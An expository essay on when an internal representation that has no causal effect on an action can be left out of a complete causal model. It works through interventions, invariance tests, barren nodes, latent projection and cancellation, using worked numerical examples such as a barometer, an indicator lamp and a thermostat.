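# Epiphenomenal Representations: Invariance under Intervention and Omission from a Causal Model

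## What an epiphenomenal representation is, and what a complete causal model contains

An epiphenomenon is a by-product that has no effect on the process that produces it. The word began in medicine and passed into the philosophy of mind. It is now also used in the study of brains and computer systems, where researchers can often read information from a system's internal state and then have to ask whether that information affects what the system does.

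A representation R is an internal variable of an agent whose values carry information about something, such as a stimulus, a plan or the agent's own state. An action A is the behaviour whose probability we want to predict. R is epiphenomenal with respect to A if no intervention on R changes the probability of A. Whether a complete causal model of the agent can therefore omit R and predict A equally well depends on how we define "intervention", "complete" and "equally well", whose everyday meanings are too imprecise to settle the question.

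### The bell of the clock

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, late nineteenth-century doctors used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it. William James seems to have introduced the term "epiphenomenalism" in 1890. The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet had already raised the hypothesis in 1755 that the soul merely watches the movements of its body.

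The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave its best-known statement in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He compared the soul, if there is one, to the bell of a clock, and consciousness to the sound the bell makes when the works strike it. He also compared consciousness to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which has no influence on the engine's machinery. Huxley argued this first for animals and then for people. He held that the feeling of willing an act is a sign of the brain state that causes the act, and does not itself cause anything.

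Huxley's comparison implies that consciousness is an effect, as the bell's sound is an effect of the works, and that it has no effects itself, as the sound moves nothing in the works. For the first claim, he pointed to an experiment that anyone can do with a pin, in which a change in the nerves comes immediately before the sensation. His evidence for the second was weaker. He relied on frogs that still hopped and swam after losing parts of the brain and so, he supposed, all consciousness. This suggests that hopping can happen without consciousness, but it leaves open whether consciousness contributes to a hop when it is present. Huxley himself wrote only that he saw no evidence of such an influence.

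The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) explains that philosophers who defend epiphenomenalism about experience today still hold both claims. The definition of an epiphenomenal representation keeps only the claim about having no effects, and narrows it to effects on a single action, A. R need not be an effect of the process that produces A, and it may affect things other than A. For example, a clock's bell is epiphenomenal with respect to the position of the hands, even though it may wake the household.

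### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To make "no intervention changes the probability" exact one needs a model in which interventions have a definite meaning. The computer scientists Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, give the standard construction. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a set of background terms that stand for chance and unmodelled circumstances, and one equation for each variable:

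x = f(direct causes of X, chance term of X)

Each equation describes one mechanism, which works independently of the others. A probability distribution over the chance terms determines the probability of everything else in the model.

The model's graph has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the arrow means that changing X makes a difference to Y for at least one way of fixing all the other variables. An arrow therefore marks a direct cause, but whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. Adding a variable that lies between X and Y may replace the arrow with a chain of two.

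An intervention, written do(R = r), replaces the equation that normally determines R with R = r and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into R but none of the arrows out of it. P(A | do(R = r)) is the probability of A in the altered model, and in general it differs from P(A | R = r), the probability of A among the cases in which R happens to have the value r.

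A barometer shows the difference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, atmospheric pressure drives both the reading on the dial and the coming of a storm, while the dial has no influence on the weather. A barometer is no agent and a storm no action, but let R be the dial and A the storm, and put in some invented numbers. The pressure is low on half of all days. The dial is wrong on one day in ten, whatever the pressure. A storm follows on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and on 10 per cent of the others. Then:

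- P(A | R = low) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Anyone who sees the dial at "low" can infer that the pressure is probably low too.
- P(A | do(R = low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Anyone who turns the dial to "low" by hand learns nothing about the pressure, and the storm is as likely as on any other day.

Setting the dial by hand doesn't always show whether it affects the storm. If the experimenter first looks up the pressure and then sets the dial to match, dial and storm stay correlated although neither causes the other. A drug trial can mislead in a different way, because the act of giving the pill may help the patient through a placebo effect while the substance in it does nothing. An intervention in the strict sense is "surgical", meaning that any change it makes in A happens only through R.

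### The invariance test

The definition of an epiphenomenal representation now becomes a formula, the invariance test:

P(A | do(R = r)) = P(A) for every value r

The left side is the probability of the action after someone sets R to r, and the right side is its probability without intervention. The barometer dial satisfies the equation because both sides equal 0.45 wherever the needle is set. *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (Jalaldoust and Zabeh, 2025) uses the same comparison for brain waves and behaviour, although its general definition also conditions on a set of predictors.

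The test is relative to one action, so "epiphenomenal" needs the qualifier "with respect to A." If the barometer is on a ship whose captain takes in sail when the needle drops, the dial still passes the test for the storm but fails it for the captain's order.

The invariance must also hold for every value of R. If R has a hundred values and setting it to just one of them changes the action, R is not epiphenomenal. The requirement includes values that R would never take in the circumstances, because an intervention sets R regardless of them. An experimenter who has tested a few values has shown invariance only for those values.

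There is a less obvious point in the right-hand side. One might have written the test without it, as a comparison among interventions:

P(A | do(R = r)) = P(A | do(R = r′)) for all values r and r′

Galles and Pearl adopt this condition as their probabilistic definition of causal irrelevance, and they show that it is weaker than equality with the undisturbed probability. In their counterexample, R copies a hidden fair coin, and A happens whenever R and the coin agree. Without intervention, R and the coin always agree, so P(A) = 1. If R is set to either heads or tails, the coin agrees with it half the time, and the probability of A falls to 0.5. The probability of A is therefore the same whichever value R is set to, but it differs from the undisturbed probability.

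This cannot happen with observation alone, because P(A) is an average of the probabilities P(A | R = r) and must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. It can happen with interventions because an intervention both sets the value of R and cuts R off from its usual causes. Constancy means that the value chosen for R makes no difference to the probability of A, and equality means that cutting R off makes no difference either. An experiment that compares R switched on with R switched off, but has no undisturbed control group, can establish constancy without establishing equality. The invariance test here always requires equality, the stronger condition.

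### The joint invariance test and causal irrelevance

Setting R while everything else runs freely can hide an influence. If some other variable moves along with R and pushes the action the opposite way, the two may cancel. The joint invariance test closes this gap by repeating the comparison while other variables stay fixed:

P(A | do(R = r), do(W = w)) = P(A | do(W = w)) for every value r, every set W of other variables in the model, and every setting w

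If W is empty, the formula reduces to the plain invariance test. If W contains every variable in the model except R and A, the test comes close to what a missing arrow from R to A means, which is that changing R makes no difference to A when all other variables are held fixed.

The quantifier over every W comes from the stricter of two definitions in Galles and Pearl. On their deterministic definition, R is causally irrelevant to A if, for every W and w and for every state u of the background terms, A takes the same value whatever value someone gives to R. In symbols, with A_rw(u) for the value that A takes in state u after R and W have been set to r and w:

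A_rw(u) = A_r′w(u) for all u, r, r′ and w

This condition compares single outcomes, whereas the joint invariance test compares probabilities. Any variable that is causally irrelevant in this sense passes the joint test. In each state u, setting R to the value it already has leaves A unchanged, and so does setting R to any other value, because R is causally irrelevant. A therefore keeps its undisturbed value in every state, and averaging over the states gives equal probabilities. But a variable can pass the joint test without being causally irrelevant. Setting R differently can turn A on in some states and off in others, and the probability of A stays the same if these changes balance. In the coin example, heads and tails both give A a probability of 0.5, but on every toss the choice between them determines whether A happens.

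The choice of definition affects what an experimenter may infer. Galles and Pearl imagine a study of rats in which diet has no effect on tumours while exercise is held constant, and exercise has no effect while diet is held constant. Under the deterministic definition, it follows that changing diet alone, with exercise left free, also has no effect. This does not follow under the probabilistic definition, and the counterexample again uses a hidden coin. Exercise normally copies the coin, and diet controls the tumour as long as exercise and coin agree. Holding exercise fixed means that it no longer always matches the coin, and diet then has no visible influence. Tests with other variables held fixed therefore cannot replace the test with them left free, and the joint test has to include both. Galles and Pearl found only two qualitative rules that constrain probabilistic irrelevance in all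 models. They found five for the deterministic notion, to which *A Calculus for Causal Relevance* (2013) later added three more axioms.

An assumption called stability closes this gap. An irrelevance is stable if it holds however the equations change in form, as long as each keeps the same variables. It then depends on the structure of the graph rather than on a numerical coincidence. In a stable model, changing R leaves the probability of A unchanged exactly when no chain of arrows leads from R to A. This theorem assumes that the whole model is stable, which no experiment on R alone can establish.

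### What a complete model contains

A complete causal model contains every common cause of two or more of its variables, so the variables' chance terms are independent of one another. It can leave out a cause that acts on only one of its variables, because that variable's chance term covers it. It can also leave out a condition that never varies, such as the oxygen around a gas flame.

Galles and Pearl's standard example has five variables. The season influences both rain and the sprinkler, each of which wets the pavement, and wetness makes the pavement slippery. If the five chance terms are independent, the model is complete. It stays complete if wetness is omitted, with rain and the sprinkler now acting directly on slipperiness. But omitting the season makes the model incomplete, because rain and the sprinkler are still correlated and the model no longer contains their common cause.

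The model in the coin example was incomplete in this way because it omitted the coin. If the coin is added as a variable, the joint test shows that R affects A. With the coin held at heads, A is certain when R is heads and impossible when R is tails.

Completeness matters for prediction because of a relation called screening off, a term of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. X screens off R from A if R tells nothing more about A once one knows X:

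P(A | X, R) = P(A | X)

In a complete model without feedback loops, the direct causes of A together screen off A from every other variable that is not an effect of A. In the barometer example, the pressure screens off the dial reading from the storm. On a low-pressure day, the chance of a storm is 0.8 whether or not the dial reads correctly.

Screening off concerns what one can learn from observation. As the philosopher Papineau remarks, "controlling for" a variable in this sense takes no experiment, only attention to the right conditional probabilities. Screening off therefore doesn't show what an intervention would change, so it is no sign that a variable is epiphenomenal. For example, rain causes slipperiness even though wet pavement screens off rain from slipperiness.

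### Three meanings of "predicts equally well"

Leaving R out of a model means averaging over its values to get a model of the remaining variables. Whether this smaller model predicts A as well as the full one depends on what the forecaster has measured and what the forecast is for.

If the forecaster has measured all direct causes of A, the two models predict equally well when P(A | all direct causes, R) = P(A | all direct causes). The dial meets this condition because reading it doesn't improve the prediction of a forecaster who already knows the pressure.

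More often, the forecaster has measured only some of the direct causes of A, or none. The comparison is then between P(A | X, R) and P(A | X), where X is the set of recorded variables. With no pressure reading, the barometer's owner can estimate the probability of A as 0.73 or 0.17, depending on the needle. Without the barometer, the best estimate is 0.45 every day. R is a proxy here, a variable that does not cause A but carries information about an unmeasured cause of it.

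A forecast can also be about what would happen if someone changed one or more of the remaining variables. Two models predict equally well in this sense if they give the same P(A | do(X = x)) for every set X of remaining variables and every setting x. For example, if a machine could force the pressure down, the chance of a storm would be 0.8, and the models with and without the dial both give that figure.

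### The omission argument

With these terms the argument for leaving out an epiphenomenal representation runs as follows.

1. M is a complete causal model of an agent, and R and A are among its variables.
2. R is epiphenomenal with respect to A: P(A | do(R = r)) = P(A) for every value r.
3. If no intervention on a variable changes the probability of A, that variable does no causal work in bringing A about.
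4. So R does no causal work in bringing A about (from 2 and 3).
5. Leaving a variable out of a complete model worsens the prediction of A only if that variable does causal work in bringing A about.
6. So M without R predicts A as well as M does (from 1, 4 and 5).

Premise 2 can use either the plain invariance test, as stated, or the stronger joint test. "Predicts as well" in the conclusion can refer to forecasts from all the direct causes, forecasts from some of them, or forecasts of interventions, and premise 5 must use the phrase in the same sense. The two tests and three senses give six versions of the argument, and a counterexample to one may not refute another.

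## An indicator lamp: why a variable with no effect on the action can be left out

The omission argument succeeds when R is an indicator lamp. Suppose a machine has a sensor S, which is on with probability 0.4. The machine performs action A with probability 0.9 if S is on and 0.2 if S is off. A lamp R on the casing shows the state of S correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether S is on or off, and nothing in the machine reads the lamp. The chance terms of the three variables are independent, so the model is complete. Its graph has one arrow from S to R and another from S to A. Jalaldoust and Zabeh call this shape a fork and use it to represent the hypothesis that neuronal firing drives both brain waves and behaviour.

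### Watching the lamp and setting the lamp

Sensor and lamp can combine in four ways:

| Sensor | Lamp | Probability of the combination | Probability of the combination together with the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.342 |
| on | off | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| off | on | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 |
| off | off | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.57 × 0.2 = 0.114 |

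The last column adds up to P(A) = 0.48. An observer who looks only at the lamp can do better than that:

- P(A | R = 1) = (0.342 + 0.006) / (0.38 + 0.03) ≈ 0.849
- P(A | R = 0) = (0.018 + 0.114) / (0.02 + 0.57) ≈ 0.224

Now suppose someone wires the lamp to a battery, so that it stays lit whatever the sensor does. The sensor is still on 40 per cent of the time and the machine still responds to it as before:

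P(A | do(R = 1)) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

Cutting the lamp's wire gives the same figure for do(R = 0), so the lamp passes the invariance test. It also passes the joint test, because the machine acts with probability 0.9 when S is held on and 0.2 when S is held off, whether or not the lamp is lit.

The table also shows that S screens off R from A, meaning that P(A | S, R) = P(A | S). When the sensor is on, the chance of action is 0.342 / 0.38 = 0.9 with the lamp lit and 0.018 / 0.02 = 0.9 with the lamp dark. When the sensor is off, the chance is 0.2 in both cases.

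An observer who watches the sensor and guesses the likelier outcome is right 84 per cent of the time, and watching the lamp as well does not change this figure. An observer who sees only the lamp is right about 81 per cent of the time, and one who sees neither is right 52 per cent of the time. Like the barometer dial, the lamp is useful only as a proxy. The omission argument therefore holds here for forecasts from all the direct causes and, as proved below, for forecasts of interventions, but not for forecasts made without the sensor reading.

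### Why the lamp's term disappears

The result does not depend on these numbers. In a complete model without feedback loops, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For the machine the product is:

P(s, r, a) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(a | s)

Suppose that such a model contains a variable R with no arrows out of it. The proof that R can go takes four steps.

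1. The value r appears in only one factor, P(r | direct causes of R). Every other factor gives the probability of some other variable given that variable's causes, and R is not among them.
2. Leaving R out means adding up the product over all values of r. The factors that do not contain r are the same in every term, so they can move outside the sum.
3. Only the sum of P(r | direct causes of R) over all r remains inside. It equals 1, because R must take some value. For the lamp, the sum is 0.95 + 0.05 when the sensor is on and 0.05 + 0.95 when it is off.
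4. What remains is the product of all the other factors, which is the model one gets by deleting R and the arrows into it.

For the machine, this leaves P(s, a) = P(s) × P(a | s). The lamp's reliability does not appear in this formula, so the model would be the same whether the lamp was right 60 per cent of the time or always. The smaller model is also still complete, because R has no effects and so cannot be a common cause of anything.

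The proof extends to interventions. Setting a variable X removes the factor for X from the product and leaves the others in place, a rule that *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017) calls truncated factorisation. If X is not R, the factor for R remains and still sums to 1, so the models with and without R agree on P(A | do(X = x)). If X is R, removing its factor leaves the product from step 4. Setting R therefore gives the same distribution over the other variables as leaving R out, so any variable without outgoing arrows must pass the invariance test.

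The proof assumes a graph in which R has no outgoing arrow. An experimenter has to infer that the arrow is missing from a passed test, and this inference can be wrong, for instance when two influences cancel.

### Barren nodes

Researchers who compute with probabilistic networks call a variable like the lamp a barren node. *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) credits the removal of such nodes to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which introduced an algorithm for finding the best decisions in a graph of choices and uncertain quantities. Removing barren nodes first reduces the remaining computation.

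For a given question, let J be the variables whose probability we want and K the variables whose values we already know. Shachter (2013), in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, calls a node barren with respect to J and K if it is in neither set and no chain of arrows leads from it to a member of either.

This definition covers whole chains. Suppose a camera films the lamp and saves the video to a file. The lamp now has an effect, so the four-step proof does not apply to it directly. But the file has no effects, so we can remove it first, then the camera, then the lamp. Shachter's proof works this way for any barren node. In a graph without loops, as long as the node we want to remove still has effects, direct or indirect, at least one of them has no effects of its own and can be removed next.

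We can remove the chain only if nobody has read the file. Once someone has, the file belongs to K, and the lamp lies on the path between it and the sensor. The entry in the file is evidence about the lamp, the lamp is evidence about the sensor, and the sensor bears on the action. The calculation then has to include the lamp, even though the lamp still has no influence on the machine. Shachter stresses that a node is barren only with respect to a particular J and K. The invariance test is relative to an action, but does not depend on what anyone has observed.

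A barren node need not be independent of the variable we want to predict. The lamp, for example, is strongly correlated with the action. *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* (2013) describes an example in which methods that look only for independence would keep the entire network. Deleting unobserved nodes without outgoing arrows, one after another, shrinks the network without changing the answer.

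Shachter's arrows, however, record one way of splitting a joint distribution into factors, not what causes what, and most distributions can be split in several ways. One could also describe the machine with an arrow from the lamp to the sensor and another from the sensor to the action. The lamp would then be lit with probability 0.41, and the sensor would be on with probability 0.927 if the lamp is lit and 0.034 if it is dark. All the probabilities in the table would be the same, but the lamp would no longer be barren with respect to the action. One needs a graph whose arrows are causal to conclude from a missing arrow that a variable has no effect.

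### Mediators and distant causes

A variable with no effect on the remaining ones can be left out, but so can some variables that do affect them. Shachter proves that *any* node can be removed from an influence diagram. One reverses the node's outgoing arrows one at a time with Bayes' theorem, adding other arrows where the probabilities require them. Once the node has no outgoing arrows, it is barren and can be removed.

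A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose the sensor drives the machine only through a relay M, which always closes when S is on and opens when S is off. The machine acts with probability 0.9 if the relay is closed and 0.2 if it is open. Averaging over M gives back the original model, in which S acts on A directly. An observer who knows the sensor's state learns nothing more about the action from the relay, so P(A | S, M) = P(A | S), just as with the lamp. But the relay does affect the action, since P(A | do(M = closed)) = 0.9 and P(A | do(M = open)) = 0.2.

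If the lamp never erred either, relay and lamp would always agree. Nobody could then tell from a record of normal operation, however long, which of the two drives the machine, but someone could find out quickly by setting each by hand.

Suppose the relay is less reliable. It always closes when the sensor is on, but it also closes by accident one time in eight when the sensor is off. The machine now acts with probability 0.9 if the relay is closed and 0.1 if it is open. Averaging over the relay still gives the original model, since the chance of action with the sensor off is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2. That model correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the sensor. But omitting the relay makes predictions of single actions less accurate, because an observer who sees the relay while the sensor is off can replace the estimate of 0.2 with either 0.9 or 0.1.

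Distant causes can be left out too. Suppose the sensor detects parcels on a conveyor belt. A parcel is present half the time, and the sensor is on with probability 0.75 if there is a parcel and 0.05 if there is none, which again makes 0.4 overall. Once we know the state of the sensor, the parcel adds nothing to the forecast of the action, so Shachter's algorithm can ignore its node. But the parcel is still a cause of the action. Putting one on the belt makes the probability of action 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, and keeping the belt clear makes it 0.235.

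The original three-variable model, in which S is on 40 per cent of the time for no stated reason, could have come from this larger one by omitting the parcel. The parcel's influence would then be part of the sensor's chance term. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) describes an engineering method that has the same effect when it removes continuous variables from a network. Some of the remaining variables, which were fixed functions of the removed ones, become random, and their probabilities reflect the uncertainty about the missing causes.

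The lamp still differs from the relay and the parcel in one respect. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves in two separate theorems that a smaller model can exactly replace a larger one if the omitted variables appear in no other variable's equation, or if nobody ever intervenes on them. The lamp satisfies the first condition. When someone sets it by hand, the model without the lamp is still right about the sensor and the machine, because the lamp affects neither. The relay and the parcel satisfy only the second condition. If someone jams the relay open, the model without the relay still gives the machine a 0.9 chance of acting when the sensor is on, but the true figure for the faithful relay is 0.2. An omitted variable has no effect on the remaining ones only if the smaller model stays right about them when someone sets that variable.

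### What survives when any variable is removed

Since any variable can be averaged out, we need a way to keep track of the causal information that the smaller model retains. For graphs, the method is latent projection, which Richardson and colleagues credit to Verma and Pearl. It turns a graph with omitted variables into a graph of the remaining ones, with two kinds of edge:

- an arrow from X to Y if the original graph has a chain of arrows from X to Y on which every variable in between has been omitted;
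- a double-headed arrow between X and Y if omitted variables connect them as a common cause would, with arrowheads pointing into both X and Y and no two arrowheads meeting at an omitted variable in between.

If we omit the relay, the chain from sensor to relay to machine becomes a single arrow from sensor to machine. If we instead omit the sensor from the original model, a double-headed arrow joins the lamp and the action. This arrow is correct, since the two are correlated and neither causes the other, but the model is now incomplete, like the pavement model without the season.

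Omitting the lamp requires no new edges. Richardson and colleagues prove that when the remaining variables include all the causes of their members, making them an ancestral set, latent projection amounts to deleting the other nodes and their arrows. The sensor and the action form an ancestral set because the lamp causes neither. In other cases, as *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) points out, the distribution of the remaining variables may not faithfully fit any ordinary graph of single-headed arrows.

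This can matter even for a variable with no effect on the action. Suppose two flawless cameras film the lamp, and a modeller leaves out the lamp but keeps the cameras. When both cameras show a lit lamp, the true probability of action is 0.849, as before, because the second camera only repeats the first. A modeller who draws an arrow from the sensor to each camera and treats their errors as independent will count the same evidence twice and get about 0.897. Latent projection prevents this mistake by adding a double-headed arrow between the cameras. The arrow is needed because the lamp, though epiphenomenal with respect to the action, is a common cause of two variables that are still in the model.

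For the equations behind a graph, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, define the corresponding operation, marginalisation. One solves the equations of the omitted variables for their inputs and substitutes the solutions wherever those variables appear. For the relay this means:

a = f(m, chance term of A) and m = g(s, chance term of M)

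become

a = f(g(s, chance term of M), chance term of A)

Substitution removes the relay's symbol but puts its function g and its chance term into the equation for the action. The lamp can be removed without any substitution because no other equation contains its variable, r.

Bongers and colleagues prove that the smaller model gives the same probabilities as the larger one for the remaining variables, both without intervention and under every intervention on those variables. The proof uses the fact that removing a variable before an intervention gives the same equations as removing it afterward. For example, it doesn't matter whether we remove the relay before or after setting the sensor. Even counterfactual probabilities stay the same, such as the chance that the machine would have acted had the sensor been on, given that the sensor was off and the machine did nothing.

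The theorem requires the omitted equations to have exactly one solution for every input. Models without feedback always meet this condition, but models with feedback may not. In one of the paper's examples, the equation for X₂ contains X₂ itself and reduces to x₂² = x₁², while X₃ copies X₂. If someone sets X₁ to 3, X₃ may be 3 or −3. A function of X₁ can give X₃ only one value, so removing X₂ would change what the model implies about X₃.

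Some evidence of missing arrows survives even when a common cause has gone. Richardson and colleagues discuss a graph in which X₁ affects X₂, both of these affect X₃, and X₃ affects X₄, while a further variable X₀ affects X₂ and X₄. Without X₀, the graph no longer implies that any two of the remaining variables are independent, whatever else one conditions on. It does still imply that the following sum is the same for every value of X₁:

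Σ over x₂ of P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) × P(x₂ | x₁)

Once someone has set X₃, changing X₁ makes no difference to X₄. A researcher can therefore check whether observational data fit the claim that X₁ influences X₄ only through X₃, even without measuring X₀.

Other information is permanently lost. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) gives an example of two graphs that share the visible variables b and c but differ in their unobserved structure. Both graphs allow any correlation between b and c, and in both the correlation disappears under an intervention on either variable, so no experiment on b and c can distinguish the two graphs.

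### After-effects of the action

One kind of variable passes the invariance test but still breaks the omission argument, even when all direct causes of the action are known. An example is a memory E that records after each occasion whether the machine acted, with 95 per cent accuracy. Overwriting the memory does not change what the machine did, so P(A | do(E = e)) = 0.48 for both values of e. The joint test gives the same result, because the memory cannot influence an earlier action, however the sensor and the lamp are set.

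But reading the memory is informative, even for someone who knows the sensor's state:

- P(A | S = on) = 0.9, which becomes 0.994 if the memory says that the machine acted and 0.321 if it says that the machine did not.
- P(A | S = off) = 0.2, which becomes 0.826 or 0.013.

An observer who has only the sensor reading guesses correctly 84 per cent of the time, which rises to 95 per cent if the observer also has the memory. The memory does not help cause the action, but leaving it out makes the guesses worse, so premise 5 of the omission argument is false for such a variable.

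Screening off does not help here, because the direct causes of an action screen it off only from variables that are not its effects. Whether the machine acts depends partly on the sensor and partly on chance, so the memory carries information about the action that the sensor does not. If the sensor determined the action completely, anyone who knew the sensor's state would already know what the machine did, and the memory would add no information.

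The proof of omission still applies to the memory because it has no outgoing arrows. Deleting it doesn't change the joint probability of sensor, lamp and action, so the smaller model is right about the variables it contains. But an observer who can read the memory may lose information by ignoring it. In Shachter's terms, the memory is barren until someone reads it, at which point it becomes part of K, the set of observed variables.

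Researchers often work from recordings, and a measurement averaged over a period that runs past the start of an action may include traces of the action itself. A variable measured this way can seem to improve a forecast of the action when it actually reflects the outcome. A memory of the action cannot improve a forecast made beforehand, because the memory does not exist yet.

The omission argument therefore also needs the premise that R is not an effect of A. Neither version of the invariance test can establish this, because both set R and watch A. Testing it requires setting A and watching R. Forcing the machine to act leaves the probability that the lamp is lit at 0.41, but raises the probability that the memory records an action from 0.482 to 0.95.

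## Parity and back-up routes: when a test shows no effect but the variable is a cause

The lamp and the memory pass the invariance test because neither influences the action. But a variable that does influence the action can also pass, even in a complete model whose probabilities we know exactly.

### Parity

Suppose an agent contains two independent variables, R and M, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent acts exactly when they differ. Staircase lights often work like this, with one switch at the top and one at the bottom.

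| R | M | Does the agent act? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1/4 |

If someone sets R to 1, the agent acts whenever M is 0, and if someone sets R to 0, it acts whenever M is 1. Either way it acts half the time, just as it does without intervention. So P(A | do(R = r)) = 1/2 = P(A) for both values, and R passes the plain invariance test. Yet an observer who sees both R and M predicts every action correctly, while an observer who sees only M does no better than chance.

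The omission argument based on the plain test therefore reaches a false conclusion about forecasts from all the direct causes. Premise 3 fails because R helps determine the action, although no intervention on R alone changes the action's probability. By symmetry, M also passes the test. A modeller who removed every variable that passed would therefore describe the agent's actions as random, although they are perfectly predictable.

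The model without R still gives the correct probabilities for interventions on M, since P(A | do(M = m)) = 1/2 in both models. As with the unreliable relay, the forecaster loses accuracy on single occasions.

Papineau discusses Pearl's version of this example, in which a bell rings if two coins show the same face, and describes it as a kind of accidental cancelling. It is accidental because it depends on the other coin being fair. If M is 1 with probability q, then P(A | do(R = 0)) = q and P(A | do(R = 1)) = 1 − q, which are equal only if q = 1/2. With q = 0.6 they are 0.6 and 0.4, and R fails the test. With q = 0.51 R also fails, but an experimenter would need about 9,800 trials at each setting of R for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

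If we change the agent so that R always copies M, the two never differ, so P(A) = 0. Intervening to set R breaks the copying. R then differs from M half the time, whichever value we choose, so P(A) rises to 1/2. The probability of A is therefore the same for both settings of R but different from its value without intervention. Galles and Pearl's hidden-coin example shows the same pattern, but this model has no hidden variables.

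The two agents are the extremes of a range of cases. If R agrees with M with probability c, whatever the value of M, the undisturbed probability of action is 1 − c, while setting R always makes it 1/2. These probabilities are equal only when c = 1/2, which makes R and M independent.

In the copying agent, R fails the invariance test, but a forecaster can omit R as long as nobody intervenes on it. The agent then never acts, and a model without R predicts this correctly even if someone sets M. When R and M are independent, R passes the test, but the forecaster needs R to predict what the agent does.

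### Faithfulness and cancellation

Researchers who infer causes from data usually exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that influences do not cancel exactly. In Papineau's formulation, two uncorrelated quantities have no causal link, and if a set of variables screens off one quantity from another, every causal link between them runs through that set. Faithfulness applies the same idea to correlations that stability applies to interventions.

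The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancies, which also raise the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pregnancy adds 10 cases per 10,000 women, that the pill lowers the chance of pregnancy by 30 percentage points, and that the effects add up. The indirect route then removes 3 cases per 10,000. If the direct route adds exactly 3, women who take the pill have thromboses as often as women who do not, although the pill affects the risk in two ways.

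The usual defence of faithfulness is that such a balance requires an exact coincidence. Let a be the direct effect of the pill, b the effect of pregnancy, and c the amount by which the pill lowers the chance of pregnancy. The total effect is a − bc, which is zero only if a = bc. The combinations of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has zero volume in three-dimensional space. If the three numbers came from a distribution with a joint density, the probability that they lie on this surface would be zero.

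The same reasoning covers larger linear models, where the total effect is a polynomial in the strengths of the individual arrows. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume, and in this sense faithfulness holds for "almost all" parameter values. In the parity example, that set is the single point q = 1/2.

Papineau agrees that exact cancelling would be an "unlucky freak", which researchers can ignore in practice, but he says that philosophers who want to define causation as a pattern of correlations cannot ignore it, because their definition would make such a case impossible, not just improbable. He also considers approximate cancelling a practical danger, because researchers estimate independence from finite samples. Parameter values close to the surface where effects cancel exactly do fill a volume. If the pill's direct effect were 3.1 cases per 10,000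 instead of 3, the remaining difference of 0.1 would be too small for any survey of ordinary size to detect.

The defence also assumes that the parameters are something like a random draw. They are not in a regulated system, such as a house with a thermostat. Let O be the outdoor temperature and H the number of degrees by which the furnace warms the house, so the indoor temperature is I = O + H. A thermostat set to 20 degrees adjusts the furnace until H = 20 − O. When it gets one degree colder outside, the house loses one degree directly and gains one from the furnace, so I stays at 20.

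Outdoor temperature therefore passes the invariance test with respect to indoor temperature. A winter's records would show no correlation between indoor temperature and either outdoor temperature or furnace output, although the latter two together determine indoor temperature. To see the effect of outdoor temperature, one has to hold furnace output fixed. Indoor temperature then changes degree for degree with outdoor temperature.

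The two influences cancel because the thermostat adjusts the furnace to balance them. If someone improved the insulation, the thermostat would turn the furnace down until they balanced again. A less precise thermostat that offset only nine-tenths of each change would let the house cool by a tenth of a degree for every degree the outdoor temperature fell. The better the regulation, the smaller the effect an experimenter could find. Animals regulate their body temperature and blood sugar, so exact or nearly exact cancellation should be much more common in them than the argument from random parameters suggests.

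### How the joint invariance test repairs the argument

The joint test detects the influence in all these examples because it also compares settings of R while holding other variables fixed. In the parity example, when M is held at 0, the agent always acts if R is 1, never acts if R is 0, and acts half the time if nobody sets R.

With the joint test, we can also prove the omission argument's conclusion for forecasts from all the direct causes. Suppose the model is complete and has no feedback loops, R passes the joint test with respect to A, and R is not an effect of A. Let X be the direct causes of A other than R.

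1. Let W contain every variable except R and A, and set all of them, together with R. The only equation that still matters for A is its own. Write g(x, r) for the probability of A that this equation gives when X has the values x and R has the value r. Then P(A | do(R = r), do(W = w)) = g(x, r), where x is the part of w that belongs to X.
2. By the joint test, this probability equals P(A | do(W = w)), which does not depend on the value chosen for r. So g(x, r) is the same for every r, and we can write it as g(x).
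3. We can therefore delete R from the direct causes of A without changing any probability in the model. The remaining direct causes are X.
4. In a complete model without loops, the direct causes of A screen it off from every variable that is not its effect. R is not an effect of A, so P(A | X, R) = P(A | X).

The parity example fails at step 2, because g(0, r) is 0 for one value of r and 1 for the other. The memory from the previous section passes step 3 but fails at step 4, because it is an effect of the action. Forecasts of the effects of interventions on the remaining variables need no such proof, because averaging over a variable preserves these forecasts in any model without loops.

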